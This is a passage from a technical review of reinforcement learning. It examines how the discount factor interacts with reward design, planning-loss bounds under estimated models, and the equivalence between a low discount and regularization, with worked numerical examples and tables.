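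They credit the shifted reward's success at 0.99 to better exploration, because lowering all rewards makes untried actions look attractive. The shift may also help by penalizing every extra round, since a search ends when the genetic algorithm finds the string. This penalty discourages the slow policy that discounting favors. At γ = 1 no such correction is needed, and the penalty distorts the task by making the agent minimize rounds as well as tests. But the best policies at γ = 1 are only about 3% worse than at 0.99, while learning is far less stable, so most of the damage appears to come from unstable learning.

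Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the estimates explode at high discounts, since a constant b shifts them by b/(1 − γ). But the size of the network's updates rose sharply at 0.99 as well, and then settled at a similar level for all four discounts from 0.99 up. They conclude that exploding estimates don't fully explain why only 0.99 works.

The best discount also depended on the algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test without the shifted reward, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. With the naive reward, no discount helped much. With the scaled reward, PPO improved from 6.62 tests per bit at γ = 0.9 to 5.97 at γ = 1. That was still slightly worse than the theory-derived policy, and the gap was much larger for longer strings.

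Nguyen and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to the variance of the returns it learns from, which are computed over whole sampled trajectories. At γ = 0.99 this variance stayed around 20 for runs of any length, but without discounting it grew steeply with the length of the run. DDQN learns from one step at a time, so the variance affects it less. Variance can't fully explain PPO's results, because PPO also did badly at γ = 0.99, where the variance was low. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a setting that reduces the variance, a modified version of PPO, and an automatic search over seven settings, but none of these made PPO competitive beyond the shortest strings.

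### Tuning the reward and the discount together

If the best reward depends on γ and the best γ depends on the reward, tuning one with the other fixed can miss the best pair. Booth and colleagues suggested a joint search for this reason. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues tested the idea with an automatic search on four simulated tasks.

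They first mapped how the best reward weights depend on γ for a lunar lander, whose task metric is the time it takes to land. They combined 100 values of γ with 100 values of one reward weight at a time and trained PPO ten times on each combination. The best weight on the distance to the landing pad changed a great deal with γ, and the best γ changed with that weight. The best weight on speed depended less on γ, and the best weight on tilting hardly depended on it at all. So the dependence varies between reward terms, and a designer may be able to ignore γ when tuning some of them.

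They then searched over the reward weights alone, the learner's settings alone, and both together, with the same computing budget. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the second algorithm in the table, also learns a policy with a neural network.

| Task, with its metric | Algorithm | Defaults | Reward only | Settings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, distance walked | PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
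| Humanoid, distance walked | SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wiping a table, dirt removed | SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Four-legged walker, distance walked | PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Lunar lander, landing time (lower is better) | PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

The joint search was clearly better for the humanoid and slightly better for wiping. On the walker, it did about as well as a search over the settings alone. Although it had many more combinations to explore, it usually caught up with the better of the other two searches after about a third of the budget.

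These results don't isolate γ, because it was tuned together with the learning rate and several other learner settings. Each partial search also tuned either the reward or the settings and kept the other at its default values. A human designer can alternate between the two, so a search that did the same would be a fairer comparison with human practice. Still, the winning discounts ranged from 0.83 for wiping to 0.999 for the lander under PPO, and Dierkes and colleagues tell readers to use each set of reward weights only with the settings found alongside it.

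The wiping task also shows why the search needs a task metric separate from the reward. Under the default reward, a robot arm can again earn more by loitering, leaving some dirt and touching the table until time runs out, than by cleaning the table quickly. Policies from the joint search removed more dirt than those from the search over settings alone, but earned less of the default reward (127 against 134). Selecting candidates by the default reward would therefore have favored the policies that removed less dirt.

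Language models can now do the designer's work. *Eureka* (2023) describes a system in which a language model writes reward functions as code and an evolutionary search refines them, for example by changing constants, rewriting formulas or adding terms. If γ stays fixed during such a search, the search keeps the rewards that work at that γ, as a person's trial and error does. It can also try many more candidates than a person can, so it has more chances to find one that works only at that γ.

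## Why can planning with too short a horizon give a better policy?

A lower discount factor can work better even when nobody has tuned the reward to it. An agent that plans from limited data relies on predictions that are partly wrong, and a lower discount factor gives less weight to the distant ones. Jiang and colleagues formalized this idea in theorems.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays in a room. If it leaves, it receives nothing for that step and ends up either in a room that gives 2 per step forever or in one that gives nothing. The true chance of reaching the better room is 30%. The agent has left twice before and reached the better room both times, which had a 9% chance of happening, so it estimates the chance at 100%.

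At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and leaving appears to be worth 198, so the agent leaves, but leaving is actually worth only 59. At γ = 0.4, staying is worth 1.67 and leaving appears to be worth 1.33, so the agent stays, which is the better choice when evaluated at γ = 0.99. The shorter horizon helps only because it heavily discounts a late payoff that the agent happened to overestimate. If leaving always led to the better room, the agent would lose 98 by staying, again evaluated at γ = 0.99.

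### Planning loss

The agent in this example estimates its model by counting, then computes the optimal policy as if the model were exact. Jiang and colleagues call this certainty-equivalence control.

The planning loss is the gap between the best possible policy and the one the agent computed:

planning loss = the largest value, over all starting states, of V*(s) − V^π(s)

Here π is the optimal policy in the estimated model at the planning discount, V^π(s) is its expected return from state s, and V*(s) is the highest expected return any policy can achieve from s. Both returns use the true dynamics and the evaluation discount. In the example, the planning loss is 41 if the agent plans at 0.99 and zero if it plans at 0.4.

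With an exact model, planning at the evaluation discount gives zero loss, so a lower discount can only save computing time. A lower discount may also reduce the loss when the model is estimated.

### A smaller set of candidate policies

Jiang and colleagues treat this as overfitting, as when a very flexible curve fits a small data set closely but predicts new points badly. In planning, policies correspond to the curves and the estimated model to the data. The planning discount controls how many policies the agent is effectively choosing among.

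Their Theorem 1 makes this precise. For fixed states, actions and rewards, Π(γ) is the set of policies that are optimal at γ under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only immediate rewards count, so this set contains a single policy, provided no state has two actions tied for the highest reward. As γ rises, the set can gain policies but never loses any. If the highest immediate reward differs between at least two states, then for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

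Jiang and colleagues prove that the set never loses a policy by changing the dynamics so that the agent moves less often. For example, a policy that is optimal at γ = 0.5 under some dynamics is also optimal at γ = 0.9 if, at every step, the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before. Each move then takes nine steps on average, and a reward that comes after one move has an average weight of 0.5, the same as under the original dynamics at γ = 0.5. The agent also collects each state's reward repeatedly while it waits, which multiplies the return of every policy by five and leaves their ranking unchanged. For any γ and a higher γ′, the required probability of staying put is (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ).

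The proof of the lower bound also uses dynamics chosen to make a given policy optimal. The agent stays forever in whichever of two states it reaches, the state with the highest reward or another with a lower reward. In every other state, the policy's chosen action leads to the better of these two, and any other action leads to the worse one. When γ is close enough to 1, the difference in future reward outweighs any difference in immediate reward, so the policy is optimal.

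Theorem 1 does not establish how fast the set grows in between. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* estimated this by drawing random dynamics for ten-state problems until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count grew gradually with γ, and the fitted curve, 11e^γ − 10, rises from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. That is far below 256 because the theorem's count also includes policies that are optimal only under very unusual dynamics.

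### The two-term bound

Theorem 2 limits the planning loss. It assumes that the agent knows the reward function, that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the agent has sampled every action in every state n times. Write H for the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) and H_eval for the evaluation horizon 1/(1 − γ_eval). With probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R(H_eval − H) + 2RH² × √(ln(2|S||A||Π(γ)|/δ) / 2n)

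The first term bounds the return that short-sighted planning can lose when the model is exact. It falls to zero as the planning discount approaches the evaluation discount, and more data doesn't reduce it. With an evaluation discount of 0.99, a planning discount of 0.9 and rewards up to 1, it equals 100 − 10 = 90. No policy can have a return above 100, so this term alone allows a loss of 90% of that maximum.

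It is so large because it counts as lost all the reward that the lower discount factor ignores. A policy that ignores distant rewards usually collects many of them anyway.

The second term comes from errors in the model, so it shrinks with more data. It contains H twice because the return the agent predicts can be as large as RH, and because prediction errors accumulate over about H steps. The logarithm grows with the number of candidate policies, since having more candidates makes it more likely that one looks much better than it is.

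Here is the whole bound for ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1, and 95% confidence. For simplicity, the calculation counts all 1,024 policies at every γ.

| Planning γ | First term | Bound, n = 100 | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 100.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 142 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 289 | 101 | 82.1 |
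| 0.99 | 0 | 5,218 | 522 | 52.2 |

As data accumulates, the lowest entry moves from γ = 0 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, so the bound shows that less data favors a shorter horizon. Its values are too loose to be of practical use, because even with 10,000 samples of every action in every state, the lowest entry is 95, and no policy can lose more than 100.

In this example, the number of candidate policies matters much less than H². Going from one candidate to all 1,024 raises the second term by 43%, while going from γ = 0 to 0.99 multiplies H² by 10,000. The number of candidates matters more in larger problems. With 1,000 states and two actions, going from one candidate to all of them multiplies the second term by about 8. In small problems, though, the bound favors low discount factors mainly because errors accumulate over long plans, and only slightly because there are fewer candidate policies.

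Theorem 2 requires non-negative rewards, but hand-written rewards usually include penalties. In a task that never ends, a designer can make every reward non-negative by adding a constant, which raises every policy's return equally, as *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves. This also works in a task that ends, provided the agent keeps receiving the constant afterward. R then becomes the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, so a single large penalty can greatly increase it. For the walking robot with a fall penalty of 50, the theorem's first term is about 4,500 with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, even though the robot's best and worst possible returns differ by only about 200.

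Jiang and colleagues also prove a version for an agent that has to estimate the rewards from data. It replaces the count of policies with Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the predicted values of different policies could match random noise. This complexity clearly rose with γ in their simulations, though they did not prove that it always does.

### What happened on random problems

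The experiments support the direction of the effect the theory predicts much better than they support the size of its bound. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to any of five randomly chosen states, average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the evaluation discount was 0.99. For each problem, they simulated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 ten-step random walks, and planned with 11 different discounts from 0 to 0.99.

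The planning loss was U-shaped as a function of γ. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, and the two were positively correlated in almost every individual problem, but the average best discount stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. The data sets averaged only 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. With so little data, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, so it overestimates how short-sighted the agent should be.

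In a similar test with known rewards, they compared each policy's return in the estimated model with its return in the true world. As γ rose, the return in the estimated model kept improving, while the true return improved and then got worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* replicated the U shape on problems from the same distribution. *POMRL* also reproduced it, then improved the model without more data by mixing the estimated transition probabilities with the true average over a family of related tasks. This raised the best planning discount and lowered the loss, so the model's accuracy matters whether or not it comes from more data.

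Random problems are a favorable test for short horizons, because the agent keeps moving to nearly random states and its earlier choices soon stop affecting where it is. Lefebvre and Durand measured how much return an agent loses by being short-sighted in similar problems with exact dynamics. Even at γ = 0, the loss from the worst starting state averaged only about 4% of the best possible return. In the task of reaching a distant door, however, an agent at γ = 0 may lose all of the return.

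Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on one larger problem, RockSample, in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. The planner had an exact simulator but too many states to search completely, so it sampled possible futures from its current position. Limiting the length of these samples served the same purpose as lowering γ. An intermediate length gave the highest reward, and the best length increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

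Jiang and colleagues also tested a way to choose the planning discount without knowing the true dynamics. It splits the data into three parts, plans with two of them at each candidate γ, and evaluates the policy in a model estimated from the third, using the evaluation discount. Each part serves once as the test, and the method selects the γ with the highest average value. On random problems, this came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. They caution that a small test part gives a biased estimate of a policy's value, because chance events look more predictable than they are. The procedure requires a known evaluation discount and a fixed reward function, and engineers who tune a reward by hand often have neither.

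### Tetris and errors that data does not remove

An earlier result involved a different kind of error. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained a program to play Tetris, where players score by completing lines. A line counts the same whenever it is completed, so the natural discount is 1. The program cleared about 4,000 lines per game when trained at that discount, but slightly more than 20,000 when trained at discounts from 0.84 to 0.88. The best earlier results from this family of methods were about 6,000.

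The program approximated the value of each position with a simple formula based on features of the board. No simple formula can fit all positions exactly, so some error remains however much the program plays. Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into an error from changing the discount and an error from the approximation. Their bound on the discount error is the same as the first term in Theorem 2. Under an assumption about the quality of the approximation, the standard bound on the approximation error grows like H³. In an example with a true discount of 0.9, the total bound is lowest when the program plans with a discount of about 0.8.

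They found this explanation unsatisfactory because the standard bound is far too loose at high discounts. The actual error can grow only in proportion to H, because returns grow no faster than that. The H² in Theorem 2 makes its bound too loose for the same reason, which is why some entries in the table exceed 100.

Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are infrequent compared with errors. Each piece has four squares and a line has ten, so a line takes 2.5 moves on average, while the approximation can be wrong at every move. Lowering the discount factor should therefore reduce the accumulated error more than the useful reward. But for a true discount factor of 0.99, the resulting bound predicts a benefit only when the approximation error can reach about 40, which is roughly the highest return possible at one line per 2.5 moves. Neither bound fully explains the well-documented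 fivefold improvement.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about infrequent rewards. It describes lowering the discount as infeasible for long tasks with sparse rewards, such as reaching a goal. The two claims refer to different degrees of sparseness. A Tetris player at γ = 0.86 can still clear several lines within its horizon of about seven moves. At that discount, a lone reward 200 steps away keeps less than a trillionth of its value, so even a tiny estimation error will outweigh it.

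Approximation errors may also explain why long horizons remain difficult when data is plentiful. According to Theorem 2, enough data should remove the advantage of a short horizon. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) trained agents on up to 1,000 times as much recorded data as is typical. Many methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance, and several techniques for shortening the horizon helped substantially. Those techniques need not involve lowering the discount factor, so the result supports the broader point about horizons more than it supports any particular value of gamma.

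### When a short horizon costs little

The first term in Theorem 2 depends only on the discounts and the maximum reward. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) assumed an exact model and asked which features of a problem make short-sighted planning harmless. Lefebvre and Durand restate one of that paper's bounds using two such features.

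Value variation, κ, is the difference between the best and worst starting states, measured by the optimal return at the planning discount. Action variation, δ, is the largest effect that the choice of action can have on where the agent goes next. It ranges from 0, when actions have no effect, to 2, when two actions never lead to the same state. The loss from short-sightedness is then at most

(δ/2) × κ × (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ_eval(1 − δ/2))]

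With an evaluation discount of 0.99, a planning discount of 0.9 and rewards up to 1, the bound comes to:

| Value variation κ | Action variation δ | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the maximum) | 2 | 90 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| any | 0 | 0 |

The top row reproduces the 90 from Theorem 2, so this is the worst case. The possible loss is much smaller if all states are about equally good. Weak actions reduce it much less, unless they have almost no effect. Lefebvre and Durand mention recommender systems as a possible application, since planning ahead gains nothing if today's recommendation doesn't affect tomorrow's options.

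By contrast, a large one-off penalty makes the value variation large. At γ = 0.9, the walking robot's expected return is about 8 during ordinary walking and −50 when it is about to fall. The value variation is at least 58, so the bound does not guarantee that a short horizon is safe.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) extend the analysis to estimated models. They measure loss at the Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes, and split the loss into a bias from short-sightedness and a variance from the estimated model. In their bound, lower value variation reduces both terms. The bound is tighter than Theorem 2 in roughly 80% or more of their random problems. Calculating it requires the true dynamics, so they offer it as a guide to choosing a discount.

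They also studied agents that can't see the full state. They took 10,000 random ten-state problems and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as they merged more states. An agent that can't tell states apart gains little from planning to reach a particular one. With a single observation, γ = 0 was enough.

They then trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart, with a reward of 1 for every step until the pole fell, up to 500 steps. With accurate sensors, the highest discount they tried, 0.98, worked best. With moderate sensor noise, some lower discounts did better, and with heavy noise none of the discounts they tried worked. They trained ten agents per setting on one simple task, and the experiment can't separate a change in the best policy from a change in how easily PPO learns it.

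### Another measure called the effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use "effective horizon" for a measure of how much searching an agent has to do to find the best action, not for 1/(1 − γ) steps. They set γ to 1 throughout.

They define it through a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, completes each one m times with random actions, and averages the total rewards. It then takes the first action of the best sequence. If there are A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

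k + log_A(m)

where m is the smallest number of random completions that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and k is chosen to make the sum as small as possible. With three actions, one step of exhaustive search and 81 random completions, the effective horizon is 1 + 4 = 5.

Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon can differ widely from 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 50 steps, with no further choices in between. It prefers the later reward only if γ is above 0.986, which corresponds to 1/(1 − γ) of about 72 steps. The effective horizon is 1, because trying each option once shows which is better. Now suppose that one sequence of 50 actions earns a reward at the end and every other sequence earns nothing. That sequence is optimal at every γ above 0, but a random search would almost never find it,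 and the effective horizon is about 50.

Their measure predicts how hard a task is to learn. They calculated it for 155 deterministic games and grid worlds. Bounds based on it ranked the tasks by difficulty about as well as one learning algorithm's results predicted another's. In about two-thirds of the tasks, it was optimal to choose each action as if all later actions would be random. These results don't determine which γ an engineer should use.

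### If the designer can change the reward

Theorem 1 concerns the number of policies that can be optimal as the dynamics vary and the reward function stays fixed. Jiang and colleagues remark that if the reward could vary with the dynamics, every policy could be optimal at every γ. For any policy, a reward function can give 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for all others. Following the policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, so the policy is optimal at any γ and under any dynamics.

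A designer who tunes a reward by hand can change it between training runs and so make other policies optimal. Within one run the reward is fixed, and Theorem 1 holds. At γ = 0, each reward without ties makes one policy optimal, so in a ten-state problem with two actions, 1,024 suitable rewards can make every policy optimal in turn. A low discount factor therefore doesn't limit the complexity of the whole design process in the way it limits that of a single run.

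A designer who searches over rewards and keeps whichever policy looks best in a model with errors can end up with a policy that exploits those errors, even at γ = 0. Testing each policy on the real robot reduces this danger, because every test adds new information and can expose a policy that works only in the model.

Trying a few rewards loosens the bound in Theorem 2 only slightly. If the designer writes K rewards before seeing the data, the set of candidate policies becomes at most K times as large, which adds at most ln K to the logarithm in the bound. With four rewards, about the average number that Booth and colleagues' participants tried, the second term at γ = 0 rises by 10% in the ten-state example. An automated search through thousands of rewards could reach every policy. A designer who writes each reward in response to the previous result may also reach more policies than one who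 writes the same number in advance.

The reward can also limit the choice of policies. If it gives 1 for one particular action in each state and 0 for the rest, the set Π(γ) contains a single policy at every discount, even 0.999. The agent then cannot overfit by planning, but the designer has to know the right action in every state. Most hand-written rewards combine terms that score the current action with terms that depend on what happens later.

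The first term of Theorem 2 also assumes that planning and evaluation use the same reward. The fall penalty of nearly 12,000 that made the robot careful enough at γ = 0.9 favors standing still at 0.99, so a loss measured at 0.99 would be a poor measure of how well the robot walks. The relevant loss from the low discount factor is the loss in the task metric under exact dynamics, which Theorem 2 doesn't bound. This loss could be zero at γ = 0.9 if the designer chose the penalty well.

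## What kind of regularizer is a low discount, and when does it fail?

Regularization restricts or penalizes a learner so that it fits the noise in limited data less closely, but it introduces some systematic error. In Jiang and colleagues' theorem, a low planning discount limits the number of candidate policies, but the theorem doesn't show which estimates the discount changes. Later researchers found forms of regularization that are exactly equivalent to a low discount. In effect, a low discount shrinks every prediction about the future by the same proportion, regardless of how many observations support it. This works well when the data set is small and evenly spread, but less well when the agent has much more data about some parts of its world than others.

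### A penalty on large values

Many algorithms learn by temporal differences. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the return from each state. After moving from s to s′ and receiving the reward r, it changes V(s) by

α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

where α is the learning rate. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these updates at a low discount γ are identical to updates at the evaluation discount γ_eval with a penalty on V(s)². The proof starts by taking the factor γ/γ_eval out of the bracket:

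α(γ/γ_eval) × (ξr + γ_eval V(s′) − ξV(s)), where ξ = γ_eval/γ

Since ξ is greater than 1, ξV(s) equals V(s) plus a surplus of (ξ − 1)V(s). With λ = (ξ − 1)/2 and α′ = αγ/γ_eval, the update becomes

α′(ξr + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − 2λV(s))

This is an ordinary update at γ_eval except for its last term. That term is the slope of λV(s)², so it pulls V(s) toward zero, more strongly for larger values.

A discount of 0.9 gives the same update as a discount of 0.99 with a penalty weight λ of 0.05, a reward scale ξ of 1.1 and a learning rate about 9% lower. Suppose V(s) = 5, V(s′) = 6, r = 1 and α = 0.1. At 0.9, V(s) changes by 0.1 × (1 + 5.4 − 5) = 0.14. At 0.99, it changes by 0.0909 × (1.1 + 5.94 − 5 − 0.5) = 0.14, where the final 0.5 is the penalty term. Lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the penalty weight to 0.49 and the reward scale to 1.98.

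Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 also, in effect, enlarges every reward by 10%. This is easy to miss because the reward function in the code stays the same. The scaling alone doesn't alter the balance between a fall penalty and a per-step bonus, since all rewards grow by the same factor, but the penalty on large values does.

The penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulates, because its weight depends only on the two discounts. Even with unlimited data, the estimates converge to the low-discount values. An engineer who wants less regularization has to raise γ by hand.

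A low discount pulls values toward zero, which in tasks that end is also the value of an attempt that is over. Because of this pull, the car that was penalized at every step preferred crashing at γ = 0.99 but not at 0.9. This reversal would happen even with a perfect model and no noise. A low discount can therefore change which behavior the reward favors, as well as steady the estimates.

### Tests on grids and simulated robots

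Amit and colleagues first tested the idea on random 4 × 4 grids. One cell had an average reward of 1 and the others had averages between −0.5 and 0.5. Moves succeeded with a probability that varied from cell to cell. The agent estimated the values of a policy that moved at random, using 50-step walks and an evaluation discount of 0.99. Averaged over 1,000 grids, a lower discount clearly reduced the error when there were few walks. An L2 penalty, which penalizes the squares of the learner's parameters, helped about as much. With a method that solves for all the values at once, regularization helped at every data size they tried.

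With 400 separately sampled transitions, a lower discount helped more when the samples covered the states evenly. Amit and colleagues had predicted this because the algorithm applies the lower discount's penalty only to states it visits, so rarely visited states receive less of it. But L2 regularization also helped more when coverage was even, although its penalty doesn't depend on how often states are visited. Uneven data must therefore also reduce the benefit for some other reason.

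The other property was the mixing rate, which is how quickly the agent's position stops depending on where it started. With data from two 50-step walks, a lower discount helped more when mixing was slow, probably because such walks cover little of the grid. Slow mixing also makes a short horizon more harmful, consistent with the earlier finding that short-sightedness does little harm when an agent keeps moving to nearly random states. But it increases the estimation error that a short horizon can suppress, and this mattered more in these tests. The agent was only evaluating a fixed policy, however, so short-sightedness couldn't lead it to a bad choice.

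When the agent also had to improve its policy over five rounds of data collection, lowering the discount and adding an L2 penalty again gave similar gains. Combining them could help considerably more.

Amit and colleagues ran their deep-learning tests on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. They allowed at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored each final policy by its undiscounted total reward. With all 200,000 steps, discounts around 0.99 worked best. With fewer steps, lower discounts generally did better, such as 0.8 on Ant, a four-legged walker. (The number of runs per setting is given as 20 in the main text and 100 in the appendix.) The discount and the L2 penalty no longer gave similar results. Each was better on some robots, and the L2 penalty was often better with very little data.

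The best discount changed with the amount of data while the reward stayed the same, which supports the regularization explanation. The optimum near 0.99 is weaker evidence because, as Amit and colleagues note, 0.99 was already common practice on these robots, and a reward that suits 0.99 would also produce an optimum there.

### A guess that the agent might land anywhere

For a planner that treats its estimated model as exact, *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* gives another equivalent of a low discount. Planning at γ produces the same optimal policy as planning at γ_eval in a world where, at every step, the agent jumps to a uniformly random state with probability

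ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval

and otherwise moves as estimated. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, extended the proof to jumps that follow any distribution, provided that it is the same for every state and action. Whatever the agent does, the chance of a jump then adds the same amount to the value of its action. A constant added to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy of an endless task, so we can drop it. What remains is the original world with the discount γ_eval(1 − ε), which is γ.

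The agent that overrated leaving its room after two lucky trips still chose to stay at γ = 0.4, where staying beat leaving by 0.33. The equivalent jump probability at γ_eval = 0.99 is about 60%. If the agent plans at 0.99 and expects jumps among the three rooms with that probability, staying is worth 100 and leaving 99.67, so it again stays, by the same margin of 0.33.

In tasks that end, the equivalence holds only if jumps also apply to finished attempts, so that a jump can return a fallen agent to walking. If finished attempts stay finished, the constant applies only while the attempt lasts. It then acts as a per-step bonus for staying alive, which can cause loitering, or as a penalty if the average state has a negative value, which can cause deliberate crashes. An engineer who replaces a low discount with random jumps in the model could therefore get a different policy.

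*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for algorithms that learn values without a model. In these algorithms, a low discount amounts to averaging each next state's estimated value with the same constant. This brings the estimates closer together, as Amit and colleagues' penalty does.

### The same distrust for every action

A statistician would normally trust a uniform guess less as real observations accumulate. One way to do this is to add a fixed number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over all possible next states, to the real ones for each action. Rathnam and colleagues calculated how many imaginary observations a low discount implies:

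(γ_eval − γ)/γ × the number of real observations

The number of imaginary observations grows in step with the real ones, so the guess never loses influence. For discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, the comparison with five fixed imaginary observations looks like this:

| Real observations of an action | Imaginary ones implied by γ = 0.9 | Weight of the guess | Weight with five fixed imaginary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
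| 5 | 0.5 | 9% | 50% |
| 50 | 5 | 9% | 9% |
| 500 | 50 | 9% | 1% |

The discount puts too little weight on the guess where the agent has hardly any data, and too much where it has plenty. In the room example, only a discount below 0.5 stops the agent from leaving because of two lucky trips. Suppose that elsewhere the same agent can take a reward of 1 now or 3 after three steps, and has tested the second option thousands of times. At γ = 0.49, the later reward is worth only 0.35, so the discount that stops the agent from pursuing an unreliable gain in the room example also makes it give up a reliable one here.

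On small problems, Rathnam and colleagues compared lowering the discount with adding a fixed number of imaginary observations. When every action had the same number of real observations, the resulting policies were equally good, as the theorem implies. When the counts varied by chance, the imaginary observations gave better policies over a range of regularization strengths, both on random ten-state problems and on River Swim. In River Swim, an agent can swim upstream with difficulty toward a large reward or drift downstream to a small one. But on the random grids in the 2024 article, the two methods performed about equally well.

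The uniform guess can be a poor one. In River Swim, one action usually moves the agent left and the other right. A guess that included this knowledge beat both the uniform guess and the low discount.

The experimental evidence that uneven data makes a low discount do badly is weaker than the algebraic argument. The 2021 comparison also predicted that a low discount would do worst on uneven data, but found no clear pattern. It made the data uneven by restricting the starting states or by following the optimal policy, and both methods change more than the counts.

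### Adjusting the strength for each action

Rathnam and colleagues propose a separate weight for each action in each state, chosen to minimize the expected squared error of the estimated probabilities. With c observations, the best weight on the uniform guess is

K/(K + c)

where K is large if the true outcome is very random and small if it is predictable. For an action that leads to one of two states with equal probability, in a world of ten states, K is 1.25. The guess then gets a weight of 20% after five observations and 0.25% after 500.

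The formula needs the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't have, and using estimates instead fails in the room example. After two trips with the same outcome, leaving is estimated to be perfectly predictable, so K is zero and the agent relies entirely on those two observations. Rathnam and colleagues also describe a safer version, which draws many sets of probabilities that fit the data and picks the weight with the lowest error across them. In their tests, it came close to the best single setting without any tuning. Results were similar in a simulator of monthly chemotherapy decisions, where a low discount and a fixed uniform prior performed about equally well, and both could do much worse at the wrong strength.

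The model-free version did worse than the model-based methods and even worse than a single fixed setting. It was designed to reduce the error of each value separately, but a policy depends on how the values compare with one another.

Rathnam and colleagues point out that state-specific discounts, which may look like a simpler solution, aren't equivalent to state-specific weights on a guess. The proof requires the added constant to be the same everywhere, and different discounts break that condition. *AdaGamma* (2026) describes a way to learn state-specific discounts in deep reinforcement learning.

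In a task with a penalty for every step, lower discounts in poorly understood places can make the agent seek them out. Suppose two actions give no immediate reward and lead to states that are both worth 50. The agent uses a discount of 0.99 for the action it knows well and 0.9 for the unfamiliar one. Their values are 49.5 and 45, so the agent sensibly prefers the familiar action. If both states are worth −50 instead, the values are −49.5 and −45, and the agent prefers the unfamiliar action.

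### Other remedies for an overfitted plan

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested two alternatives that do not change the discount. In the first, the planner assumes that the agent will take a random action with probability ε at every step, so it places less value on plans that depend on a long, exact sequence of moves. On the random ten-state problems, the planning loss was again U-shaped, this time as a function of ε, and the best ε was larger when there was less data. The curves were almost a mirror image of those for the discount.

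The bounds on how much the two methods can lose are also nearly the same. With an exact model and rewards up to 1, planning with an ε of about 9% can lose at most 90.9, while planning with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 can lose at most 90.

Despite this resemblance, the methods handle danger differently. Planning with the assumption that some actions will be random makes paths next to a cliff look risky, so the resulting policy stays away from the edge. A low discount gives less weight to any fall more than a few steps away. The 2021 comparison tested this on a grid with a reward of −100 in the cliff and −1 for every other move. With data from random moves, assuming random actions worked best on the grid, while a low discount worked best on a line with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. The ranking on the cliff grid reversed when the data came partly from the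 optimal policy. On the line, no regularizer helped when more of the data came from the optimal policy.

The other alternative is a smaller policy network. In a lunar lander task, researchers trained a model of the dynamics on 40,000 recorded attempts, then trained policies inside the model with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual simulator. Limiting the network's size reduces overfitting without changing the relative weight of early and late events, so it avoids the side effect of a low discount that matters most for a hand-tuned reward.

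### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded data and can't try anything new. The main danger is that it will overestimate the value of an action that the data hardly covers. Most offline algorithms respond with pessimism, for example by lowering the estimated values of unfamiliar actions or keeping the policy close to the recorded behavior.

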